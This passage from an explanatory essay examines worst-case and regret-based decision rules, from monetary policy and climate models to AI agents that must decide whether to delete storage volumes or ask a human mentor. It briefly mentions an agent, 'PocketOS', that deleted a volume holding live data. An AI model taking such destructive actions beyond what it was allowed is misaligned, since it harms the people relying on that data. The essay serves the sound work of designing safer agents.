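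Barlevy uses a small model to show why persistence matters. Each period's disturbance is rho times the previous one plus a new shock, and the bank offsets a fixed fraction of the previous disturbance. If the bank knew that rho was 0.7, it would offset 0.7. If it knows only that rho is between 0.5 and 0.9, and minimises its worst-case loss, it offsets about 0.77. It offsets more because persistent disturbances build up. Their variance is about four times as large when rho is 0.9 as when it is 0.5, so being wrong by 0.2 adds about four times as much to the bank's loss.

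This bank would be bold even without worst-case reasoning. If it gave rho an even chance of being 0.5 or 0.9 and minimised its expected loss, it would offset even more, about 0.82. Barlevy points out that both kinds of bank respond strongly because underestimating persistence causes a larger loss than overestimating it.

Doubt about trade-offs can have a similar effect. In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, Giannoni (2002) studied a central bank that wants to stabilise inflation and output but also dislikes moving its interest rate. The bank was unsure how strongly spending responds to interest rates and how strongly prices respond to output. In the worst case, both responses are strong. Shocks then destabilise inflation and output more, so the bank does better by moving the interest rate more. With the interest rate's response to output fixed at 0.5, its best response to inflation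 was 2.2 for a bank that knew the model and 8.3 for a bank that planned for the worst case.

In the worst case, this bolder policy would reduce Giannoni's measure of inflation variability from 0.41 to 0.10, but raise the same measure for the interest rate from 9.8 to 11.8. The bank moves the interest rate more to keep the outcomes it cares most about steadier. Its total loss would fall from 3.30 to 3.02 in the worst case, but rise from 2.28 to 2.46 if its original estimates were right.

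Whether a policy counts as bolder can also depend on which goal it is judged by. In Barlevy's simplified version of the trade-off, a shock raises inflation by 1, and the bank can lower inflation only by reducing output. If cutting output by one unit lowers inflation by one unit and the bank cares equally about both, it will bring inflation down to 0.5. If the same cut might lower inflation by only half a unit, the robust bank will bring inflation down only to 0.8. It is then more protective of output but more timid about inflation.

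### How the form of doubt changes the answer

Onatski and Stock compared several kinds of doubt in one model of the US economy. A bank that trusted the model would use response coefficients of 2.71 for inflation and 1.58 for the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output). A bank that prepared for the worst pattern of shocks and model errors, within an overall limit on their size, would raise these to 6.42 and 2.75. Onatski and Stock explain that an especially bad case for the bank is an unstable economy that policy barely affects, which calls for strong action. This resembles the third row of the table above, where the bank fears its policy is weak.

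Putting more structure on the errors made the robust policy less aggressive. When nature could change the model's coefficients over time but could not choose the shocks, the policy that tolerated the largest errors had coefficients of 3.2 and 2.3. When the errors also had to stay fixed over time, the policy's coefficient on inflation fell towards 1, well below that of a bank with no doubt about its model.

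Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, found a similar pattern in a different US model, one in which people form expectations about the future. Policy became bolder when the bank could not specify its doubt, and also when the doubt was about a one-time shift in the model's parameters. But policy became less aggressive when the bank doubted only how past conditions affect present ones. When it doubted only how past output affects current demand, the robust policy was almost identical to the one the researchers estimated from the Federal Reserve's behaviour.

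Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, traced much of the boldness to doubt about slow movements in the economy. They used the same US model as Onatski and Stock, in which inflation does not fade on its own, so output that stays above potential can push it up for years. A bank that fears errors in these slow dynamics responds strongly to any early sign of inflation. But the model was built to describe short-run fluctuations and provides little evidence about such slow changes. When Onatski and Williams limited the doubt to cycles lasting 6 to 32 quarters, the robust policies became less aggressive.

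They also showed that a bold robust policy can be fragile. One policy, which they designed to withstand a very wide range of shocks, had coefficients of 3.10 on inflation and 1.41 on the output gap. It made the economy unstable under a set of model parameters that lay inside even a 20% confidence region around their estimates. A version of the milder rule proposed by the economist John Taylor, with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, kept the economy stable throughout a 60% region.

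In the example where the bold policy failed, the interest rate's initial effect on output was about five times as strong as in the original model. A bank that moves its interest rate a lot is especially vulnerable to this error, which is Brainard's reason for restraint. But the policy's design limited the size of shocks and did not let them grow with the bank's own actions, so it left out the equivalent of the v·r² term. An agent can therefore be very doubtful about outside events while being overconfident about the effects of its own actions.

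### Two results from 2026

Recent research has produced a case for very rapid action and a case for no action. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, studied how quickly the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions when nobody knows which climate-economy model is right. They built 100 models from published components and found the best emissions path for each. They tested every path in every model and measured its regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best path for that model. The path with the smallest maximum regret eliminated net emissions by 2050. A policy that gave all the models equal weight and maximised expected welfare eliminated them nearly thirty years later.

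An agent that minimises its maximum regret compares each option with what would have been best in the same circumstances, unlike an agent that follows the multiplier rule or the max-min rule. In the disk example, deleting the files has a regret of 5 if no crash was coming, and leaving the disk alone has a regret of 105 if one was, so the regret-minimising agent deletes the files.

The climate result comes from a similar imbalance. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regrets came from models in which warming persistently slows economic growth. Rennels and colleagues also found the path with the smallest average regret, which was nearly identical until 2050. So averaging regret across the models also supports fast cuts, though both results depend on which models they included.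 The paths were also fixed in advance, so policymakers could not adjust them after learning which model was right.

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, found the opposite for a policymaker who has only noisy estimates of a policy's effects. If there is more than one target, doing nothing is the only policy with the best worst case, regardless of the data.

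To see why, suppose that two quantities will each miss their targets by 1 and that a single policy affects both. If an action of size r reduces one miss by c·r but increases the other by the same amount, the total squared miss is

(1 − c·r)² + (1 + c·r)² = 2 + 2c²r²

Doing nothing gives a total of 2, and any action makes it larger. Noisy estimates cannot rule this case out, so a policymaker who wants the best guarantee does nothing. With several policies as well as several targets, doing nothing is also the only choice that minimises the maximum regret.

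Even so, Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer a dampened response over doing nothing. Their formula is Brainard's, with the estimated effect in place of k and the variance of its error in place of v. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.2, its standard error is 0.5, and there is one target, which the policymaker would miss by 1 without acting. A policymaker who took the estimate at face value would choose an action of 5, whereas the dampened rule gives about 0.7. With a single policy and several targets, the worst expected loss under this rule is at most 10.4% higher than under doing nothing, and the rule does much better when the policy works well.

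Regret aversion favours rapid action in the climate study and can favour inaction in the study of noisy policies, so the decision criterion alone cannot explain the difference. The two studies also treat the status quo differently. Montiel Olea and colleagues assume that the policymaker knows how large the misses will be without any action, or that any uncertainty about them is unrelated to the evidence on the policy. Doing nothing therefore adds no risk from errors about the policy's effects. In the climate study, the damage from continued emissions is one of the largest unknowns, and doing little leaves the world exposed to it.

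### A test for designers

A designer can often predict the effect of doubt by asking which options leave the agent exposed to errors in its world model. These options should include waiting and asking a human, and the designer should count any harm caused by delay. For each option, the designer can calculate the worst-case distribution W and see which outcomes it makes more likely. Doubt will steer the agent away from deleting files if deletion leads to a disaster, but towards deleting them if the disaster comes from the disk filling up while the agent waits.

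When the agent can choose how much to do, the designer should also ask whether doing too little or too much would be worse. An agent clearing a disk may delete too few files, so that the server crashes, or too many, so that engineers lose records they need. The designer can change the assumed speed at which the disk fills, or the assumed value of the records, by equal amounts in each direction and compare the losses. If deleting too little causes the larger loss, doubt will probably make the agent delete more. The comparison should include errors that grow with the size of the action, because such errors made the bold monetary policy fail.

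A designer who wants the agent to leave things alone even when waiting is risky must get that preference from something other than doubt, such as a fixed penalty subtracted from the payoff of any intervention. In a choice between deleting the files and leaving the disk alone, an agent that trusts its model needs no penalty. The required penalty grows as theta falls and the agent doubts its model more. It must exceed 19.7 when theta is 20, and it approaches 105 as theta approaches zero.

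## How much should the agent doubt, and should the doubt shrink as it learns?

So far the designer has simply picked theta. Hansen and Sargent instead tie it to evidence, so that the agent guards only against models that its data could not easily rule out.

### Setting theta from past data

The designer starts with a trial theta, finds the action that the multiplier rule chooses, and works out the worst-case distribution W for that action. The designer then calculates how reliably a statistician with as much data as the agent could tell W from the reference model P. The statistician picks whichever model makes the data more likely, and can err by picking W when P produced the data or P when W did. The detection error probability is the average of these two error rates. At 50%, the statistician does no better than guessing. If the probability is near zero, the agent could already have detected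 W from its data and has little reason to guard against it, so the designer raises theta and tries again.

Suppose P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and W has the same variance but a mean of 0.2. The statistician picks W if the sample average is above 0.1 and P otherwise, so the pick is wrong only if the average misses the true mean by at least 0.1 in the direction of the other mean. With 100 observations, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and such an error happens about 16% of the time. With 1,000 observations, 0.1 is 3.2 standard deviations, and the chance falls below 0.1%.

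To turn this into a theta, suppose the agent's payoff changes by 10 for each unit change in the observation. Nature then shifts the mean by 10/theta. A designer who wants a detection error of 10% gets these values:

| Observations | Shift in the mean that leaves a 10% error | Theta |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 123 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 390 |

Theta grows with the square root of the number of observations, so the agent needs four times as much data to halve the shift it guards against.

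The method allows less caution than one might hope. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of disaster, the agent refuses the risky action once theta falls below about 42, where the chance of disaster under W is 12%. At that theta, the detection error is about 10% with data on 25 trials of the action, but 0.4% with 100 trials. A designer aiming for 10% would then have to raise theta, and the agent would take the risk. The agent can stay cautious for longer when disasters are rarer. In the deletion problem, where the chance of losing live data is 1 in 10,000 under P, it can keep asking first until it has data on roughly 2,200 deletions.

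Economists wanted such a method because theta is hard to judge on its own. Tallarini had matched US asset returns with a consumer whose risk aversion coefficient was about 50, and Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such high values in people's insurance or wages. In *Doubts or Variability?* (2009), Barillas, Hansen and Sargent reinterpreted the coefficient as doubt about the model and calibrated it by detection error. With the parameters in QuantEcon's lecture on that paper, a coefficient of 50 corresponds to fearing that consumption grows by about 1.5% a year instead of 2%. A statistician with the lecture's 235 quarters of data would confuse the two models about 3% of the time. An error rate of 10% would correspond to a coefficient of about 34. Barillas and colleagues also found that two models of consumption growth gave almost the same asset prices when the detection error was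 held fixed, which is a reason to compare agents by detection error rather than theta.

No theorem determines whether the target should be 5% or 20%. A more serious limit for an agent about to be deployed is that the method allows only for doubts that past data leave unresolved. With a million training observations and a 10% target, the worst case shifts the mean by only 0.0026. If deployment then shifts it by 0.2, the real divergence is about 6,000 times the one the agent prepared for. Even perfectly accurate training data may contain no information about later changes in conditions. A designer who expects a change has to base the amount of doubt on something else, such as the attack strength used in adversarial training or measured losses under deployment shift.

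### When theta is too small

Theta also has a lower limit, often called the breakdown point. Suppose an action's payoff is −10x², where x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The average payoff is −10, and the value under the multiplier rule is

(theta/2) · log(1 − 20/theta)

This is −11.2 at theta 100, −13.9 at theta 40 and −32 at theta 21. It goes to minus infinity as theta falls to 20.

The limit arises because the damage and the penalty both grow in proportion to the size of the loss. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than L is exp(−L/10). If nature gives such losses a small probability q, the average payoff falls by about q·L. The divergence is about q·L/10 nats, so the penalty is about theta·q·L/10. If theta is below 10, the damage exceeds the penalty, and nature can keep choosing larger losses.

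With heavier tails, no theta is large enough to keep the exact value finite. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than L is 1/L³ for L above 1. The average loss is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, so the action looks low-risk. But the KL divergence needed to shift probability toward losses near L grows only with the logarithm of L, while the damage grows with L. The exact value is minus infinity even at theta 1,000, where the mean-minus-variance approximation gives −1.5. The budget rule fails too, since any KL budget, however small, allows unlimited damage.

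If one action escapes this exposure, the rule picks it, however poor it is. This partly explains the behaviour of the central bank that was unsure of its policy's strength in the previous section. At theta 0.5, every response of x or more has a value of minus infinity, and this cutoff falls towards zero as theta does. If every action is exposed, they all tie and the rule cannot rank them. The theta at which this happens depends on the problem. In QuantEcon's saving model, doubling the variance of the shocks to the consumer's marginal utility doubles the lowest usable theta.

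A designer might not notice the failure, because an average over simulated outcomes is always finite. Capping the losses makes the true value finite too, but the value then depends largely on the cap. With the 1/L³ tail and theta at 20, a cap of 1,000 gives a value of about −590, and a cap of 2,000 gives about −1,540. Under P, the loss reaches 1,000 once in a billion trials.

Detection-error calibration keeps theta away from the limit when tails are thin. In the −10x² example, W has a variance of 21 when theta is 21, so a handful of observations would rule it out. With heavy tails, W does not exist, so this calibration cannot be done.

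### The cost in data

Strong doubt can also make a good policy harder to learn. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that learns by drawing samples from the reference model. The agent follows the budget rule, with a separate KL budget for each state and action. Their bounds on the number of samples needed depend on the budget, the discount factor and the smallest nonzero probability of any transition.

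With a discount factor of 0.99 and a smallest probability of 1 in 10,000, an agent with a budget below 0.0001 nats needs about as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. That threshold is only about a two-hundredth of the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. If the budget rises to 1 nat, the lower bound on the number of samples is about 270 times the ordinary requirement and the upper bound is about 10,000 times, leaving out constants and logarithms.

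Once the budget reaches 9.2 nats (the logarithm of 10,000), nature can put all the probability on the worst next state that P allows. The agent then only needs to know which next states are possible, and about 10,000 samples per state and action are enough for any precision the designer wants. These samples all come from the reference model, so collecting more does not show whether deployment will stay within the budget.

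### Doubt that follows the fit

The calculations above fix theta for a given data set. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it move with experience. The agent has a list of models, updates its weights on them by Bayes' rule, and values each action by averaging the multiplier values under the listed models. Its theta depends on how well the list explains the past:

1/theta = (log-likelihood ratio) / (c · t)

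The log-likelihood ratio measures how much worse the best model on the list fits the data than the best model in a much wider set, t is the number of periods so far, and c is a constant. If the list contains the truth, the average shortfall in fit per period goes to zero and theta rises without limit. If every listed model is wrong, the average shortfall settles at the divergence between the truth and the best listed model, and theta settles at c divided by that divergence.

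One of Lanzani's examples is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out, and it sees every toss. Its list of models contains only a 90% coin and a 40% coin. The 40% model is closer to the truth (0.08 nats away, against 0.31), so the agent's belief settles on it. An agent that maximises expected value then bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 per toss on average. A multiplier agent with the same belief bets on tails only if theta is above about 2.5. If c is 0.1, theta settles at about 1.2, so the agent stays out.

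Betting on heads would earn 0.2 per toss, so staying out is still worse. The agent misses this because doubt changes how it values the bets but doesn't add a better model to its list.

Lanzani compares agents whose doubt reacts more or less strongly to poor fit. When every listed model is wrong about the action they settle on, their long-run behaviour is as follows:

| Type of agent | Reaction to the average shortfall | Long-run theta | Long-run rule | Choice in the coin example |
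|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Weaker than proportional | Infinite | Expected value under the best-fitting listed model | Tails |
| Statistically sophisticated | Proportional, as in the formula | Finite | Multiplier rule around the best-fitting listed model | Out, if c is below 0.2 |
| Demanding | Stronger than proportional | Zero | Worst case over everything the list allows | Out |

A demanding agent might divide the log-likelihood ratio by the square root of t instead of by t. Lanzani likens this to the "Law of Small Numbers", the mistaken belief that small samples should closely match the true probabilities.

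The argument for the proportional rule is that, with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least close to what it could guarantee against any outcome, and close to the best possible if a listed model is nearly right. In some problems, no lenient or demanding rule achieves both. But the suitable c depends on the problem, and the proof assumes that the same listed model fits best whatever the agent does.

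Doubt of this kind can offset a modelling error or aggravate it. A firm that ignores the effect of its own output on prices produces too much, and doubt leads it to produce less. A buyer who overlooks that better goods come with higher asking prices bids too low, and doubt makes staying out of the market even more attractive.

Some agents never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank choosing between a conservative and an aggressive policy, with a model that leaves out the extra variability in inflation that the aggressive policy causes. The model predicts well under the conservative policy, so the bank's doubt fades and it switches to the aggressive one. The predictions then fail, the doubt returns, and the bank goes back to the conservative policy. For small enough c, this cycle continues forever.

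The bank measures fit on the actions it has taken, then applies the resulting theta to all actions. I think this is the most worrying feature of the model for software agents. A coding agent that spent a month reading files and running tests would build up an excellent prediction record, which would lower its doubt about deleting a storage volume, an action it had never tried. A separate theta for each kind of action would avoid this, but the agent would then have little data on the dangerous kinds.

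### Doubt that shrinks with belief

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) links doubt to the agent's uncertainty about which listed model is right. In its method, RATTL, the environment has a hidden type, such as "benign" or "adversarial", and the agent holds a probability for each type. The reference model is the average of the types' predictions. The agent follows a budget rule whose budget is the entropy of its belief times a sensitivity setting. With two types, the entropy is 0.69 nats at even odds, 0.056 nats when the agent is 99% sure, and zero when it is certain.

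RATTL measures the budget by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability nature moves and how far, because this distance stays finite even when nature moves probability to outcomes that P rules out. The agent's value always lies between the value it would get if its budget stayed at the maximum and the average value it would get if it knew the type. If the agent keeps encountering situations that distinguish the types, its belief converges on the true type and robustness no longer lowers its value.

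In the main worked example, an agent can cross a bridge by sprinting or crawling. Sprinting costs 1. It reaches a goal worth 100 if conditions are benign, but leads to a fall worth −1,000 if they are adversarial. Crawling costs 20 and always reaches the goal. The RATTL agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that conditions are benign, then sprints.

An agent that simply maximised expected value would switch at the same belief, so this switch is not evidence that the extra doubt helps. The imagined opponent can move the same amount of probability from the goal to the fall whether the agent crawls or sprints, so the two penalties cancel. If crawling were exempt from doubt, a RATTL agent with a sensitivity of 1 would wait until it was about 99.8% sure before switching.

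Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) found something similar in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, where they simulated 4,000 episodes of a drone crossing a canyon in unknown wind. The adaptive drone was about as safe as one that always planned with the maximum budget, and it earned more reward. The adaptive drone differed little from a plain Bayesian planner, which was already cautious because a crash carried such a large penalty. They expect a clearer benefit when the agent's beliefs are miscalibrated or conditions shift, but this simulation used calibrated beliefs.

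Entropy is also a poor measure of misspecification. In Lanzani's coin example, a RATTL agent would become certain of the 40% model, its budget would fall to zero, and it would bet on tails and lose forever. Lanzani's sophisticated agent would decline to bet, because its doubt depends on whether the best model fits the data, not on how much better it fits than the others.

### If the world changes after the doubt has shrunk

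Lanzani assumes that the true process depends only on the agent's current action and never changes. If the process does change, a long record of accurate predictions delays the return of doubt. Suppose the coin lands heads 40% of the time for 10,000 tosses, exactly as a listed model predicts, and the agent wins about 2,000 by betting on tails. The coin then changes to 60% heads. With c at 0.1, the agent stops betting only when the overall share of heads reaches about 54%. That takes another 24,000 tosses, over which the agent loses about 4,800.

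The designer could measure fit over only the last 100 tosses. The agent would then stop after about 70 tosses of the changed coin. But even while the model was right, chance variation would keep the agent's theta around 20 and occasionally make it turn down a good bet.

A RATTL agent has a similar problem because it assumes that the hidden type never changes. Suppose each of a drone's wind signals is right two times in three. After 20 more calm signals than stormy ones, the odds are about a million to one in favour of calm, and the budget is almost zero. If a storm then begins, the drone needs about 60 signals on average before the odds are even again. The budget is largest at even odds, so most of the doubt returns only after the drone's belief has shifted towards a storm.

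Allowing for change shortens the delay. Suppose the drone assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the wind changes between one signal and the next. It can then never be more than about 99.9% sure of calm before reading the next signal, so it needs about 30 stormy-weather signals instead of 60. The designer has to supply the 1 in 1,000 figure, and a training record with no changes in it gives only an upper limit on how often the wind changes in training conditions.

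## Can worst-case reasoning keep an agent from unprecedented harm?

In theory, worst-case reasoning can keep an agent from unprecedented harm, but only under strong assumptions. The agents in the previous section lost their doubt as their models kept predicting well, so an agent that had long predicted the results of reading files correctly could become confident about deleting a storage volume for the first time. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can stay doubtful about a first deletion however well it has predicted everything else.

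### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent starts with a countable list of world models, gives each a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history, so it can describe a world that changes over time or never returns to the same state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

At each step, the agent ranks its models by their probability given what it has observed so far, and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, beta. It then applies the max-min rule to these models, following the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest.

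Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a human or a trusted policy, who can choose an action for it. The agent also keeps a weighted list of models of the mentor. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, and it always asks if its worst-case value is zero. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.3, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks a quarter of the time.

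Cohen and Hutter prove three results:

- In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability of asking for help fades to zero.
- If beta is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Either the mentor's action brings the event about or it does not occur.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however close beta is to 1.

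The first result is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has already ruined everything meets this standard, since nobody could do better from there. Protection against ruin therefore has to come from the third result.

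### Why the agent respects precedent

Let E be the event that the agent sends a command that deletes a storage volume, and suppose E has never happened. A second model, the trap model, is identical to the true world model until E happens, and predicts a reward of zero forever after that.

Since both models have made the same predictions so far, the ratio of their weights has not changed. The true model's weight is also unlikely to fall far. If the true model is on the list, the expected value of 1/weight never rises, so Doob's inequality implies that the weight has at most a 1 in c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its starting value. The trap model's weight therefore probably stays above some fixed level too, and if beta is close enough to 1, that keeps the trap model in the set for as long as E has not happened.

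While it is there, any policy that triggers E now has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent calls the mentor. The bound that comes out of this argument is

probability that the agent ever causes E first ≤ (1 − beta) / (prior weight of the trap model)

The designer doesn't have to think of E, as long as a program of limited complexity could recognise it from the history and the proposed action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same inequality to keep the true theory in a set chosen by posterior weight, and then bounds the probability that a proposed action causes harm.

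However, if the trap model has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires beta to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model gains weight. This has a limited effect, because the trap model's weight remains a fixed fraction of the true model's. Under a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit needed to describe E roughly halves this fraction. With a ten-bit description, the fraction is about one in a thousand, and even an agent that was otherwise sure of the truth would need a beta of about 0.99999 to meet the same 1% limit.

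This makes the guarantee strongest for harms that are easy to describe. If the PocketOS agent had worked this way, and nobody had ever deleted a volume in its history, the simple event "deletes a volume" would have been enough to make it call someone, even if it didn't know that the volume held live data. If an engineer acting as mentor had already deleted a dozen staging volumes, there would have been a precedent. The protection would then have depended on a narrower event that takes more bits to describe, such as deleting a volume using a key found in an unrelated file.

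The theorem also covers good events. For example, an agent with a very high beta will not make a backup until the mentor has made one.

### Which changes in deployment break the guarantee

The results assume that the true world is on the agent's list, that true rewards never fall below some positive floor, and that the agent can do unlimited computation. They are useful only if the mentor is also safe. Different kinds of changes in deployment could violate different assumptions.

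| Deployment shift | Assumption under strain | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change at some date | None, if a listed model includes the change | That model has a low prior weight, so beta must be closer to 1 |
| The world contains something no listed model can compute | The truth is on the list | None of the three results applies |
| Rewards drop to zero | Rewards have a positive floor | The agent may never stop asking for help |
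| The mentor faces unfamiliar systems | The mentor is safe | The mentor causes the harm, which then has a precedent |
| The agent reaches situations that were rare in training | Computation is unlimited | An approximate agent's predictions may be wrong there |

The top row is encouraging compared with the agents in the previous section, which assumed a world that never changes, because here a model can describe a change. But specifying which of a million steps the change happens at takes about 20 bits. This divides the model's prior weight by about a million, so the gap between beta and 1 must be about a million times smaller.

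An adaptive attacker is an example of the second row. If the attacker simulates the agent and computes more than any listed model can, the agent's list does not include the true world.

A drop in rewards does less damage. The proof about precedent doesn't depend on the floor, so an agent whose rewards fall to zero still won't be the first to cause E. It may just keep calling the mentor, because its worst-case value is often zero.

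The final row applies to every agent anyone could build, because nobody can run the ideal one. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies an agent that plans with a learned approximation to an ideal Bayesian predictor. The approximation is accurate on average over its training data, but its errors can concentrate in situations the data rarely cover, and a planner tends to steer toward situations where its model is too optimistic.

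For returns between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the error in a policy's value by the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of entering a situation that is more than c times as common under that policy as in training. The second is the square root of 0.35·c·eta, where eta is the training error in bits of KL divergence. Even a training error of 0.001 bits makes the second term 0.19 when c is 100. Errors about a particular world can be larger still. If that world had a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and the agent's chosen branch is 100 times as common in deployment as in training, the factors of 1,000 and 100 can multiply to 100,000.

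Suwandi also gives a counterexample showing that an approximate agent can cause events the ideal agent would avoid, even if both ask for help at the same moments. This is because approximation errors can also affect what the agent does on its own.

### Newer agents that ask for help

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent pessimistic more simply. Their agent averages over all its models like an ordinary Bayesian, but the models allow rewards as low as −L, while true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could gain the agent little and lose it a lot. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or below. If L is 100 and the agent otherwise expects the top reward, it hands over control once it assigns about a 2% chance to its reward falling permanently to −100.

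The agent also hands control to a mentor at random moments so that it can learn from its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Cohen and Hutter proved no such rate. The newer safety bound also doesn't get worse when the true environment is complex.

At this rate, the agent may still rely on a mentor for a very long time. With the schedule in the theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, random handovers alone leave a mentor in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step, about 26% around the billionth, and about 4% around the trillionth.

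An agent without a list of world models needs another way to recognise unfamiliar situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is also nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between the two. They prove that even then, in general, an agent whose requests for help become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could avoid one with certainty. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter, who assume that the true world model is on a countable list.

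This problem can be solved by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless. Under that assumption, there is an algorithm for which both the rate at which the agent asks the mentor for help and the total extra risk of catastrophe go to zero.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible actions. They compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an agent that ruins everything no longer counts as a success. The agent learns slowly when situations have many features. With n features, the regret, meaning the total reward lost relative to the mentor, grows with the number of steps T as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). With ten features, halving the average loss per step takes about four million times as many steps.

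### Choosing models by weight or by divergence

Cohen and Hutter's agent guards against models that are probable given its evidence, while the multiplier and budget rules guard against models close to P, whether or not anyone has listed them. Either approach can therefore guard against a model that the other does not.

Two agents face the payoffs from the earlier worked example. Deleting a volume is worth 10 if it goes well and −100 if it destroys live data, and asking an engineer is always worth 5. The first agent has a single model, in which every deletion has a 1% chance of destroying live data. The second has two models. It gives 99% of its belief to "the volume is separate", under which deletion is always safe, and 1% to "the volume is shared", under which deletion always destroys live data. Averaging the second agent's models, weighted by belief, gives the first agent's P. The table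 shows what deletion is worth to each agent.

| Belief | beta = 0.98 | beta = 0.995 | theta = 50 | theta = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 1% chance of disaster | 8.9, delete | 8.9, delete | 6.1, delete | −14.7, ask |
| Two models, 1% belief in a shared volume | 10, delete | −100, ask | 6.1, delete | −14.7, ask |

The multiplier rule, applied to the averaged P, treats the two agents identically, but the pessimistic rule does not. Under the pessimistic rule with beta at 0.995, the agent with two models keeps the shared-volume model in its set and asks, whereas a multiplier agent with theta at 50 would delete. The agent with one model has no other model to consider, so it takes the 1% risk at any beta. A multiplier agent with theta at 20 would refuse that risk.

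So the pessimistic agent judges a known gamble by its expected value, but avoids an action if any of its probable models predicts a bad result. It has no preference for outcomes with little spread. Treating the two cases differently makes sense if the agent can get help. If the engineer deletes a volume and nothing breaks, that rules out the shared-volume model, and the agent can delete that volume by itself next time. An agent facing a known 1% fault rate would learn almost nothing from one safe deletion.

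The threshold at beta is a weakness because at 0.98 the agent drops the shared-volume model completely and values deletion at 10, which is higher than an ordinary Bayesian agent would value it. The multiplier rule has no such cutoff, since it gives extra weight to the disaster at every finite theta.

Some methods combine posterior weights with divergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) considers every Q whose posterior-weighted average KL divergence from the listed models is within a limit. With enough data, the posterior settles on the best-fitting model and the set becomes an ordinary KL ball around it, so some doubt remains even after the other models are ruled out. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) compares this set with a ball around the averaged prediction, which would again treat the two agents in the table alike.

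No distribution in a KL ball around P gives any probability to outcomes that P rules out, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that the same goes for outcomes missing from a simulation. This limit depends on the direction of the divergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes "likelihood" sets, which average the log-likelihood ratio under P instead of under Q. Moving 1% of the probability to an outcome that P rules out then produces a divergence of only about 0.01 nats. The designer still has to include that outcome among the possible ones, which is hard to do for a harm that nobody has imagined.

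### Agents that learn with incomplete models

Cohen and Hutter's approach requires one of the agent's models to describe the whole world correctly. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis can be true but incomplete, because it assigns each action a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The agent judges the action by the worst distribution in that set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements with ordinary probabilities but has only a set of distributions for what people will do.

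An agent that updates each distribution in such a set separately could abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose the agent will first see whether a server is busy or quiet, and models A and B both give each result a probability of one half. If the server is busy, the agent will get a reward of 20 under A and nothing under B. If it is quiet, the agent must choose between X, which yields 0 under A and 10 under B, and Y, which yields 4 under both.

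Before looking, the agent prefers to plan on X. That plan has an expected total of 10 under A and 5 under B, so its worst case is 5. Planning on Y gives 12 under A and 2 under B, so its worst case is 2. But if the server turns out to be quiet and the agent considers only what remains, the worst case is 0 for X and 4 for Y, so the agent switches to Y.

An infra-Bayesian agent prevents this by attaching to each distribution an offset, the expected value of the branches that did not occur. Here the offset is 10 for A and 0 for B. The agent still weights the value of the quiet branch by one half and adds the offset, which gives the original totals, so it stays with X.

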